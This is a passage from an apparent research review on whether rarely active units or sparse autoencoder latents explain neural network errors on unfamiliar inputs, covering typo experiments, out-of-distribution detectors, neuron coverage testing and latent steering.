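Some of the extra latents may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. Suresh and colleagues trained the small model's autoencoder on the same typo-free stories, so it could not have learned directions for typos. Suppose a misspelt word shifts the hidden state by one unit along a new direction that is equally close to three existing latents, which are at right angles to one another. The autoencoder can reproduce this shift by activating each of the three with a strength of 0.58, so a single change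 in the language model activates three extra latents.

Autoencoders work less well on unfamiliar data. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, used eight datasets to test how well probes worked when the data shifted. Probes trained on autoencoder latents did worse than probes trained directly on the language models' activations. Replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." while training the autoencoders improved the latent probes' average score by 1.5% for a Pythia model and 2.4% for a Gemma model. The language models were unchanged, so at least some of the weakness came from the autoencoders.

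This objection is weaker for Llama, because its autoencoder was trained on a million real conversations with chatbots, which surely contained many typos. The number of active latents also rose less in Llama, increasing by about 10% when 75% of words had typos on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions the models had seen in training. The smaller rise could be due to a better-fitting autoencoder or to the many typos Llama itself had already seen.

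The counting method could add to the effect in the small model. Misspelt stories contain a wider variety of letter sequences than clean ones, so they may activate more latents over the whole story even if no more are active at any one time. For example, a stray capital letter could activate latents for names or sentence beginnings, both common in ordinary stories. Counting the active latents at each character, and grouping them by how often they are active on clean text, would help show whether rare latents are responsible.

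Even if the extra activity is real, it may not cause the errors, because typos also make the questions harder to read. Activity and errors also don't seem to increase in proportion. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 percentage points of accuracy when 5% of words had typos and only another 6.1 when the share rose to 75%, while the count of active latents in the small GPT-2 rose steadily. Measuring both in the same model would give better evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-4o mini because they can't inspect its activations.

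### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from unit activity

Other researchers have used unit activity to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that unfamiliar images produced unusually high activations in some units of the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They therefore capped each activation at a threshold c and calculated a familiarity score from the resulting class scores.

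The table shows how clipping affected detection, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. A false acceptance is an unfamiliar image that the detector classifies as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Clipping level | False acceptances | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile of normal activations | 44.6% | 75.1% |
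| 90th percentile | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 65th percentile | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Sun, Guo and Li changed only the activations, so their result is causal evidence that unusually high activations make the detector score unfamiliar images as more familiar. This is compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, because an unfamiliar image can strongly activate fewer features than a familiar one and still produce unusually high activations in a few of them.

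However, the overshooting units are probably not rarely active. On normal images, the average activation was nearly the same across units, and so was the standard deviation. A unit active on half of all images with strength 0.8 has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A unit active on 1% of images with strength 40 has the same average but a standard deviation of about 4, so a very rarely active unit would have stood out.

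The high averages may also reflect the narrow content of the unfamiliar sets. One set consists of photographs of plants, so a unit that responds to leaves would have a high average on it even if it responded no more strongly to each leaf than usual. Comparing these photographs with ImageNet's own pictures of plants would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of subject matter.

Clipping doesn't help every network. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) tested it on a vision transformer in *Sparsity as a Key* and found a false acceptance rate of 66.2%, compared with 63.8% when using the network's highest class probability.

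*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) treats an input as familiar if normal data often put the network's neurons in similar states. This substantially improved detection of unfamiliar inputs, and networks with higher coverage tended to generalise better to new kinds of data. Unusual states aren't limited to rarely active neurons, since a neuron that is active on most inputs can still take an unusual value.

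Two groups built detectors from sparse autoencoders in 2026. Oh, Shin and Kim trained theirs on the vision transformer's summary of each image, with exactly 128 of 7,680 latents active at a time. They recorded the average activity of each class's most active latents, then measured how far a new image's activity departed from the pattern for its predicted class. Karmacharya and colleagues used autoencoders at several layers and measured the cosine similarity between an image's latents and the average for its predicted class.

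| Detector and test | AUROC | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Oh, Shin and Kim, vision transformer, five sets | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| Karmacharya and colleagues, vision transformer, same five sets | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| Karmacharya and colleagues, vision transformer, eight sets | 0.924 | 26.4% |
| Karmacharya and colleagues, ResNet-50, eight sets | 0.896 | 30.5% |

The two detectors are closer in performance than their headline scores suggest, because the three additional sets in the second test include handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, which are easy to tell apart from ImageNet photographs.

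The groups describe the underlying activity differently. Oh, Shin and Kim found that unfamiliar images activated the usual latents of their predicted class, but more weakly, which fits the familiarity hypothesis. When the network labelled an unfamiliar plant "plant pot", for instance, the plant-pot latents were partly active and those for rosehips almost inactive. Karmacharya and colleagues report that familiar and unfamiliar images activate distinct sets of latents.

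Weaker activity can't fully explain either detector's success. Halving every activation would leave the cosine similarity unchanged, and Oh, Shin and Kim divide out the total strength before they compare patterns, so the balance between latents must also change. Their limit of 128 active latents hides any rise in the total number. If some of a class's usual latents drop out, other, possibly rare, latents can take their places. Neither score accounts for how often a latent activates overall, so good detection doesn't show that rare latents are involved.

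Detection also does not show which units determine the classification, because a detector, like a probe, can use activity that has no effect on it.

### Testing neurons like lines of code

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run, because an untested line can contain an undetected fault. In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks in a tool called DeepXplore. They defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The tool altered inputs so that several networks trained for the same task would give different outputs, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests hadn't activated. It found thousands of errors, some in networks for self-driving cars.

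In 2018, Ma and colleagues introduced a related set of measures called DeepGauge. Some of these count the neurons that tests push outside the range of activations seen in training. The group called activations outside this range corner cases. The argument for both tools is that unexpected errors lie in activity that testing has neglected.

High neuron coverage depends mainly on activating rarely active neurons. If a neuron is active on 10% of inputs, 100 random tests will almost certainly activate it. If it is active on one input in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. If many undetected errors involve rarely active neurons, tests that activate more of these neurons should find more errors.

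Later studies found neuron coverage to be a poor guide to finding errors. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that coverage-based tools probably found so many errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they reached more neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage more directly in 2020 by adding a reward for it to existing adversarial attacks. Raising coverage led to fewer errors, made the inputs less natural and skewed the wrong answers towards particular classes.

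Part of the fall in errors could come from giving the attack a second goal to satisfy. Still, if unused neurons were a rich source of errors, one would expect errors to rise. The comparison with software is also flawed because a line of code carries out a particular instruction, whereas a neuron adds to a sum whose effect depends on which other neurons are active. Activating a neuron once therefore tests only one of many combinations.

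### Changing the activity on unfamiliar inputs

Suresh and colleagues came closest to correcting a model's answers by changing how it responds to unfamiliar text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors, then trained small additions to the model's attention layers to move the latents for these passages towards their average on clean versions. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 49.5% to 58.3%.

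The same change raised the score on clean passages from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap between clean and faulty text narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to unfamiliar text. The training also adjusted common and rare latents together, so learning which mattered would require adjusting them separately.

A direct test would hold units that are rarely active on normal inputs at their average values for those inputs while the network processes unfamiliar inputs. The researcher would compare the effect with that of an equally large change to commonly active units. The test inputs should have known right answers, so misspelt exam questions would suit the test better than the plants in the clipping experiment, whose species aren't among the classes the network can name. If the rarely active units cause the errors, holding them at their averages should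 restore more right answers than changing the commonly active units does, with little effect on answers to correctly spelt questions.
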